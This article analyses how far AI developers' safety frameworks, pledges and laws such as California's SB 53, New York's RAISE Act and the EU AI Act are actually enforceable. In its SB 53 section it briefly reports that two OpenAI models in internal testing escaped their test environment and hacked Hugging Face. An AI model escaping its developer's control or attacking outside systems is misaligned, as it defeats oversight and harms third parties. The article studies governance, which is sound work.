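# AI safety commitments: advertised scope and enforceable scope

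## What AI safety commitments are and when one is enforceable

An AI safety commitment is a developer's statement that it will or will not do certain things to keep its AI systems safe. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and their competitors have made many such commitments, including to test models for dangerous abilities before selling access to them and to stop building in some circumstances. In a few places, companies now face legal penalties for breaking a few of these commitments. Most carry no legal penalty, and it is usually hard to tell from the wording alone whether a company would face any consequence for breaking one.

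### Four kinds of document

Most commitments appear in one of four places. In a safety framework, a developer tells the public, and increasingly regulators, which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Developers publish a model card, or system card, alongside a new model to show users and researchers how they tested it, what risks they found and what safeguards they added. Companies make voluntary pledges in public, often jointly and to a government, to show good faith where no law requires anything of them. A patent is a document that an inventor's lawyers write for a patent office to win the right to stop others from using an invention.

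Patents are an odd fit here because a company that patents a method for shutting down a misbehaving model has not promised to use it. In the United States, a patent owner may leave an invention unused for the whole life of the patent. But people can easily take a safety patent as evidence of what a company does, so it helps to know how to read one.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls safety frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that developers currently use. These frameworks usually consist of if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, set out in a 2024 primer: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays the model. The primer's example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.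 Its developer would have to make sure that customers could not easily get such help from it. The "if" half is the trigger, the condition that must be met before the duty applies.

### Advertised scope and enforceable scope

The advertised scope of a document is what an ordinary reader would take it to promise. Its enforceable scope is the part that some identifiable person or body could get a court or regulator to apply against the developer. The advertised scope is usually larger, and some documents have no enforceable scope.

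A hypothetical AI developer promises on its website, "We test every model thoroughly before release." An ordinary reader would believe that experts look hard for ways each model could do harm before the company releases it to the public.

It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to test models thoroughly before release. Suppose the company ran automated tests for two days and then released a model that helped someone attack a hospital's computers. The company could say that two days was thorough for a model of that size, and that it tested for accuracy, since the promise does not mention danger. If the model was an update to an older one, the company could argue that it was not a new "model", and if only selected customers had access, that there was no "release". The only indisputable breach would be releasing a model without any testing, which a serious developer is unlikely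 to do.

Finding someone who could complain is no easier. A stranger harmed by the attack never dealt with the company and would probably have to sue over the harm itself, using the sentence as evidence at best. A paying customer has a contract, but probably one with standard terms that leave the sentence out. A consumer protection agency might argue that the sentence misled buyers. If a complaint succeeded, the customer might get a refund, and the agency might get a penalty or an order for the company to stop making the claim. These remedies are rather different from what the sentence seemed to offer.

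Better drafting would fix only part of this. The company could write that it will run a named set of tests for biological and cyber risks before giving any outside customer access to a model, and post the results within thirty days. Anyone could then spot a breach, but still nobody would have a clear right to enforce the commitment.

### Four questions that decide enforceability

A commitment is enforceable only if it meets four conditions. It must create a duty, and that duty must be definite enough that someone could show a breach. Some person or body must have the right to enforce it, and there must be a remedy that a court or regulator could order.

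Whether a commitment creates a duty often depends on its wording. "We will" normally creates one, while "we aim to" normally does not. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a post by the law firm Kelley Drye, finds "wiggle room" in words like "developing" and "prioritizing" in the pledges that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023. Sometimes the duty that a reader expects is missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve frameworks and finds conditions for halting development in seven. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI had none, so nobody could have held those five companies to a halt in development. A duty may also apply to very little. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025)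 notes that the July 2023 pledges covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that trailed its rivals could sign without yet having any duty to meet.

The Carnegie Endowment primer contrasts two of the earliest frameworks on how definite their commitments were. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. OpenAI assigned the scores itself, but anyone who knew a model's score and saw it released could tell whether the company had kept the rule. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed dangerous capability levels and a range of mitigations but let the company decide case by case which mitigation went with which level, so it is much harder to say what would count as a breach.

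Vagueness of this kind is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. The scores need careful interpretation because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, and because what companies wrote down may differ from what they do. But enforceability depends on the written text, and the wording often makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments.

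Whether anyone has the right to enforce a commitment is separate from whether the commitment is clear. That right brings practical powers, such as the power to issue a subpoena, which is a legal demand for documents or testimony. On 29 September 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Outsiders without that power have little information. Bengio and colleagues report that external checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard audit exists.

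A commitment can also have an enforcer when its document names none. Kelley Drye argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act on the 2023 pledges despite their loose wording, because the law lets it challenge statements that mislead consumers. The agency looks at the overall message that reaches an ordinary consumer, so the advertised scope of a promise can itself become enforceable, at least in part.

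Remedies range from an order to keep the promise to a payment of money. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, a developer that violates its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues write that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear". A statutory penalty does not settle whether a commitment is definite enough to tell when a developer has broken it. The fine is also small for companies that spend billions on computing, and the publicity may well hurt some of them more.

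### Pressure without legal force

Companies keep many promises that no court would enforce, because they need to hire researchers who care about safety, want good relations with regulators, and have investors who worry about scandal. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects recruitment or dealings with regulators. Businesses that build products on someone else's model also have reason to care about these promises, since they may inherit the model's liability risks. A large customer can write a safety promise into its own contract, which gives the promise legal force.

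Google's experience with weapons work gives some idea of how far employee pressure can go. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project known as Maven, the company announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes what happened next. In 2021 Google took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that suggested a turn back toward national security work, and employees who protested against it lost their jobs. Early in 2025 Google removed the commitment, citing competition and geopolitics. Staff pressure won the pledge and helped keep it in place for nearly seven years, but could not preserve it once the company wanted the work.

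Wildeford still thinks voluntary commitments are worth having. A company that has made one knows that people are watching, and backsliding can bring public anger and then legislation if governments and the public pay attention. Commitments can also affect the law indirectly. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that begins as a pledge and spreads through the industry can become part of the standard of reasonable care.

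The case against relying on such pressure is mostly about competition. Safety work takes money and time, so a developer that does less of it can gain on its competitors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates several systems of AI governance on six dimensions. It rates voluntary commitments by AI laboratories as "failing" on four and "strained" on two, and gives the EU's AI Act no "failing" marks. One reason is that companies revise their commitments unilaterally. The index in METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. A commitment that a company can replace within weeks restrains the company only as long as it fears the reaction. New versions are not necessarily weaker, though, and a policy on a fast-moving technology ought to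 change.

### From the first frameworks to the first laws

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced the July 2023 pledges by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September. The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Anthropic published the first safety framework that month, following an idea METR had introduced earlier in the year, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own frameworks by mid-2024.

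At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by signing a 2025 code of practice, which commits them to giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted laws covering safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

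This is roughly the path Wildeford describes for aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later built on them. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic similarly wrote of its own practices that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". At the federal level, however, Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had set AI safety requirements. In September 2026, leading developers signed another voluntary accord at the White House, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

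A reader in late 2026 therefore faces a mixture of statutes, company policies and pledges, often from the same developer and on the same subject. The way to find what binds is to take them in this order:

1. Find the document that the law reaches.
2. Break each promise in it into its parts, such as who must act, on which models and when.
3. Look for escape clauses, the wording that lets the developer avoid, change or postpone a duty without breaking its promise.
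4. Settle what any ambiguous wording requires.
5. Allow for the kind of document: read a model card as a set of factual statements, a patent by its claims, and a patent pledge by its conditions.
6. Check whether a regulator or court could punish a safety claim as deception.
7. Check whether anyone can sue on the promise itself.
8. Compare the promise with what the developer has done.

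## Find the document that the law reaches

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks and to comply with them. The law does not list tests that a model must pass or set a level of danger at which development must stop. If a developer breaks its framework, the state may sue over a commitment that the company drafted for its own website.

Suppose a framework includes the sentence "We test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before customers can use it." A developer that skipped the test in 2025 would mainly have faced bad press. A developer that skips it on or after 1 January 2026 could also owe California up to $1 million, provided the sentence is in the document that SB 53 covers. The same sentence in another policy on the same website may carry no such penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish two such documents,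 and each has named the lesser-known one as its legal framework.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires only "large frontier developers" to have a framework. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

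An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who the law covers. Instead, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes.

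SB 53 also has a narrow subject, "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. A company may well write about bias or children's safety in the same framework, but a promise on those subjects probably falls outside the duty to comply, because the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

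An incident in late July 2026 exposed a gap in these definitions. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Neither the escape nor the hack triggered the law's disclosure rules. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which generally means a death or injury, a catastrophic risk that came to pass, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that made catastrophe materially more likely. A theft of confidential data that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion usually does not qualify.

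OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission of those models a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### Write it, publish it, follow it

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the main duties of SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A company that publishes a good framework but doesn't follow it has therefore broken the law, even if nobody is harmed.

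The framework has to cover ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the risks of using its models inside the company. But the statute requires only that the developer describe how it "approaches" each topic. A developer could write that it considers outside testing case by case, and it would be very hard to catch it breaking that rule. The Attorney General could argue that a text with so little detail is not a "compliant document", although the statute doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

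The main weakness of turning a company's own words into law is that it gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A developer that writes "we will run these four tests before every release" takes on more legal risk than a rival that writes "we conduct appropriate testing".

**Changing the framework.** A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not need permission, and nothing in the section forbids weakening the framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. The 30-day rule helps, though even a poor justification seems to satisfy it. Anyone checking for a breach needs the version in force on the day in question.

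A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report, so part of a system card may be a legal filing. Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has alleged that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to.

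Other reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. A large developer sends the office summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

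**Misleading statements.** A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. Both bans cover statements made anywhere, including in blog posts and interviews.

The law makes an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose an executive announces that a model passed every test in the framework when it did not. If the executive relied on a signed report from the testing team, the exception probably applies. If the executive never asked the team, the statement might have been just as sincere, but it would be much harder to call reasonable.

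A developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later read what was withheld from the public.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes only large developers. The penalty is up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but there is no obvious remedy if they don't.

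A competitor or member of the public who spots a breach can complain to the Attorney General, but must then wait for the office to act. The current Attorney General, Rob Bonta, seems interested. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quotes him as "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the California Department of Justice has said that it is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. A future Attorney General might have other priorities.

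Employees have somewhat more power. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations. If the company retaliates, they can sue, and a court can award them attorney's fees and order the company to stop retaliating. The order protects the employee but does not make the company follow its framework.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York has followed it fairly closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework, but it gives them 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident, and it sets up an oversight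 office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind any developer.

The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties directly on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign voluntarily.

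| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must follow | Its own published framework | Its own published framework | The Act's duties, which a signatory can meet through the Code |
| Who enforces it | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
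| When it applies | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |

A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties as a signatory and must find another adequate way to show that it meets them. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines are for breaching the Act, so a signatory that departs from the Code has not automatically broken the law, though it has lost the easiest way to prove compliance. The Commission can also restrict a model or require its provider to withdraw it from the market, which could cost the provider far more than a fine.

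Signing the Code also gives outsiders a standard for judging the company's text. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, quotes the Code's requirement that a framework be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Signatories must also set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk they identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). California has no equivalent of either rule, so a vague framework carries less legal risk there than in Europe.

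The European duties also begin earlier in a model's life. Under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, a model's lifecycle starts with its main training run, and risk assessment continues throughout. The duties therefore cover a model still in internal testing, the stage at which OpenAI's models broke out in July.

A federal law could change which of these texts matters in the United States. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

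### Two documents from one developer

OpenAI has had its Preparedness Framework since 2023, and journalists and researchers usually mean that document when they write about the company's safety policy. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI states in the introduction that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under California's law.

For the EU, OpenAI describes the same document as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework, which the Code requires OpenAI to give to the AI Office. The public can therefore read the whole text that OpenAI has named as its framework under California law, apart from any redactions, but only a summary of its EU framework.

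When OpenAI (2026) announced its governance framework, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The governance framework covers models that meet the legal definitions and that OpenAI has released, and it includes internal use only "in some cases". The Preparedness Framework does not depend on a legal computing threshold, and at its highest risk level it calls for safeguards while a model is still in development.

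The two documents also list different risks. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The governance framework covers cyber offense, the full range of weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four headings that METR took from the EU Code. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework's tracked risks, so it presumably included manipulation in the governance framework because of the Code. Its coverage of manipulation is weak, since it calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers, whereas the other three categories have three tiers each.

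OpenAI's Astra model illustrates what the difference could mean in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level of the Preparedness Framework, because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The top cyber tier in the governance framework describes almost the same ability, so it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that Astra falls below it. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards at this level. Under the governance framework, OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and will not deploy a model until its remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, partly by "holistic judgment".

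The governance framework's firmest commitments are procedural. OpenAI "will complete" an assessment of the document at least every 12 months and will publish material changes within 30 days, much as SB 53 already requires. But OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

Anthropic similarly splits its commitments between two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework addresses SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the older Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy", Anthropic said in December 2025. The compliance framework covers cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, and AI sabotage and loss of control. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but no separate threshold for cyberattacks.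 Someone who read only that policy could therefore miss the legal duties concerning cyber offense.

Even "catastrophic risk" means different things in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and California's SB 53. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic says it uses the phrase for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and addresses the SB 53 definition in separate compliance frameworks. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but perhaps not the policy's.

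The commitments in Anthropic's voluntary policy vary widely in strength. Anthropic writes that it "will maintain or improve on" its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, but calls the goals in its published safety roadmaps "not hard commitments". It says it cannot commit to acting alone on its recommendations for the whole industry. It also writes that it will submit its risk reports to at least one outside expert once its models can automate AI research. That promise of external review is firmer than the "may" in OpenAI's legal document, although SB 53 probably doesn't require Anthropic to keep it.

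### Whether the better-known document also counts

SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so whether the law covers a document doesn't depend on what the company calls it. The Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy both seem to fit this definition.

The Legislature's findings support that reading. In them, the Legislature noted that the major developers had already voluntarily published "frontier AI frameworks", which must have meant documents like these two when the bill passed in September 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* likewise treats such voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53. The Legislature also told courts to construe the act liberally, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that the document "may serve some regulatory requirements".

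The state could also argue that OpenAI made an appendix of the Preparedness Framework part of its legal framework. In the governance framework, OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to that appendix for more detail on how it governs deployment. OpenAI would answer that it was only pointing readers to background material.

The companies probably have the better case. The statute requires "a" framework that covers ten listed topics, and each company has published one for that purpose and publicly identified it. A court would hesitate to impose a penalty under a document that the company had openly described as voluntary. Counting every safety policy would also give companies a reason to publish nothing beyond the legal minimum, and the Legislature wanted more transparency. OpenAI's appendix looks like the part of the voluntary documents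 most exposed to enforcement. The Responsible Scaling Policy is better protected because Anthropic expressly leaves the statutory terms to other documents.

The choice of document matters most when a company changes its policy. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. If that document is not the legal framework, the 30-day rule does not apply, and OpenAI can change it without giving California a reason.

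The ban on misleading statements applies even to voluntary documents. If Anthropic wrote in a risk report under its voluntary policy that it was monitoring all its internal AI development when it was not, that could be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Missing a roadmap goal would be different, because Anthropic had told readers that it might miss some.

### What a violation would cost

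A hypothetical developer with revenue of $17 billion in a 92-day quarter earns roughly $128,000 a minute, so the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 equals a little under eight minutes of its revenue.

The total penalty therefore depends heavily on how a court would count violations. Skipping one required test on one model might count as a single violation, or as one for every day the model stayed on sale. Even a hundred violations at the maximum penalty would cost the hypothetical developer only about thirteen hours of revenue. By contrast, the EU's 3% ceiling would be about $2 billion if the developer earned $17 billion a quarter for a full financial year.

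The penalty section of SB 53 does not mention court orders requiring a company to follow its framework. The Attorney General might be able to get one under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place. Those remedies may matter more than the fine. In November 2026, for instance, California sued OpenAI, alleging deceptive safety claims and public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

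A finding of violation could also be useful to other people. A developer selling shares would probably have to disclose it to investors, and large customers might ask for stronger terms in their contracts. The European Commission would take an interest if the company used the same document in California and the EU, as OpenAI does. A person injured by a model cannot sue for the SB 53 penalty, but the finding could help prove negligence in an ordinary lawsuit, where the million-dollar cap would not limit damages.

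## Break each promise into its parts

Promises in the same legal document can differ greatly in strength. OpenAI would violate its governance framework by skipping the yearly review, but it could go years without consulting the outside experts it "may" ask and still comply. Even after finding the right document, a reader therefore has to examine the parts of each sentence.

### A grid for reading one sentence

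Suppose a developer called Acme publishes this promise: "If a new model scores above 50% on Test B, Acme will have an outside laboratory repeat the test before release, publish the laboratory's report within 30 days of release, and withdraw the model if the report is late." A rival, Bolt, writes: "Bolt and its partners aim to carry out sufficient testing of advanced models where risks are significant."

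| Part | Acme | Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Acme | "Bolt and its partners", who can blame each other |
| Strength of the verb | "will" | "aim to" |
| Act required | An outside retest and a published report | "testing" of any kind |
| Models covered | Every new model | "advanced" models, undefined |
| Trigger | A score above 50% | Risks that Bolt considers "significant" |
| Standard | The same named test | "sufficient" |
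| Deadline | Retest before release, report within 30 days after it | None |
| Who checks | The laboratory checks the score, and anyone can look for the report | Nobody |
| What follows from a breach | Acme withdraws the model | Nothing |

An empty row is not always a weakness. A promise with no trigger applies all the time, which makes it stronger. A statute can also supply a missing consequence, as SB 53 does with its fine.

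The standard probably causes the most argument. Courts have far more practice with "reasonable" than with "sufficient", though the two words look equally vague. In negligence cases they compare what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done in the same position, and experts can testify about that. "Sufficient" means little until the company says what the testing has to be sufficient for. If Bolt had promised testing sufficient to find out whether a model can break into a bank's network, a security expert could say whether two days of automated questions were enough.

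Readers can identify most empty promises by asking what an outsider could observe that would show the promise was broken. Acme's promise would be broken if a high-scoring model had been on sale for 31 days with no report. No observation could show that Bolt broke its promise, because even a company that ran no tests could say it had aimed to run them.

Real pledges fail this test too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, the nonprofit that drafted them, describes their aim as "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI. It is hard to think of anything a developer could do that would clearly violate this.

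### How much the verb requires

Judges usually read "shall" as imposing a requirement, while "may" implies discretion. *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) concerned a statute under which the Department of Veterans Affairs "shall" reserve certain contracts for small businesses owned by veterans. The department argued that it could stop once it had met its yearly targets, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument because of the distinction between the two words.

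Companies write "will" in their commitments and rarely "shall". The two words ordinarily mean the same thing in a promise, but context can weaken "will". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued over a federal land plan in which the Bureau of Land Management said it "will" monitor off-road vehicles in part of Utah. The Supreme Court held that such a statement does not create an enforceable commitment unless the plan clearly indicates one, because a plan describes what an agency hopes to do with the money and staff it has.

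A developer could make the same argument about its safety framework, which is also a plan. The argument would be much weaker in California, where SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework.

"Should" normally makes a recommendation, and "aim to" requires an honest attempt at most. The difference is easy to miss when a document mixes several verbs, as the pledges the companies made at Seoul in May 2024 do. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, under which the companies "will" assess the risks of their models, but the assessments "should" consider what the models can do. A company that assessed a model's risks and ignored its capabilities would have done a poor job but could argue that it had kept its promise.

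### Introductions and definitions

Lawyers distinguish operative text, which imposes duties, from recitals, the introductory text that explains why the parties are acting. Most of the warmest language in AI pledges is introductory. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement from November, begins "We reaffirm our shared interest and common responsibility" and goes on to describe the signatories' "ambition", but those sentences don't require anyone to do anything.

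When an introduction and an operative clause conflict, the operative clause usually wins. An English court held in *Ex parte Dawes* (1886) that the operative part of a contract prevails if both parts are clear but inconsistent. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the US Supreme Court took a similar view of the Second Amendment, holding that its opening phrase about a well-regulated militia states a purpose but does not limit the right that follows. Four dissenting justices would have given the phrase much more weight. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU law has no binding legal force, and this applies to the 180 recitals at the start of the AI Act. An introduction can still help settle what an ambiguous duty means.

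A definition can make a word cover much less than readers would expect. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, was fired after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. Most people would call him a whistleblower, but the federal law he relied on defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he had not done before he was fired. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this law did not protect him.

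The White House pledges of 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. At Seoul, the companies defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Therefore, only the Seoul pledges cover a new model that is exactly as capable as the best existing one. Neither text covers a slightly less capable model, however dangerous it is.

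### How courts recognize a binding rule

American courts have spent about fifty years deciding when a government document binds people. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must usually invite public comments before it issues a binding rule, but it can issue a "general statement of policy" without inviting comments. Agencies therefore have a reason to label binding rules as policy, so judges have had to consider more than the label.

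The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. distinguished policy statements from binding rules in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Federal Power Commission* (1974). A policy statement does not create a "binding norm", so the agency must still justify its decision in each later case. In *American Bus Association v. United States* (1980), the same court asked whether a document imposes rights or obligations, and whether it genuinely leaves the agency free to decide otherwise.

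*Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) shows how much wording can matter. The Food and Drug Administration had set limits on aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold, in corn and called them guidance. But under its regulations, food above such a limit "will be deemed" adulterated, and the agency expected producers to seek exceptions. The court concluded that the agency had bound itself. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), an Environmental Protection Agency document on emissions monitoring ended with a disclaimer that it was only guidance. The court set it aside anyway because the rest read as a set of orders and officials treated it that way.

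More recently, the court has given the most weight to legal effect. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), it classified an EPA document on coal mining permits as a policy statement because the document did not require permit applicants or state officials to do anything.

These cases are about agencies, and a court would not apply them directly to a company's pledge, but the questions courts ask in them work fairly well for pledges too. A reader can ask whether the pledge requires something or only describes it, how much freedom it leaves the company, and whether ignoring it has legal consequences. The document's label should count for little, whether it makes the pledge sound binding or optional.

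### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and has two pages, one of them for signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

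The signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits. Each company uses internal controls to monitor its models. An internal team makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

| Part | In the Accord | Left open |
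|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Each of the six companies | Developers that did not sign, such as Amazon and Microsoft |
| Strength of the verb | "Implement", "Empower", and a closing statement that the companies "are committed to doing this" | Very little |
| Act required | Set up the four layers | How often to audit, and whether to publish the results |
| Models covered | Frontier models | No definition |
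| Trigger | None, so the duties apply throughout "training and deployment" | Whether they apply to a finished model in testing |
| Standard | "Robust" controls that operate "as intended" | What counts as robust, and whose intention matters |
| Deadline | None | When any layer must exist |
| Who checks | The internal team, the auditor and the board committee | Who the auditor is and what makes it independent |
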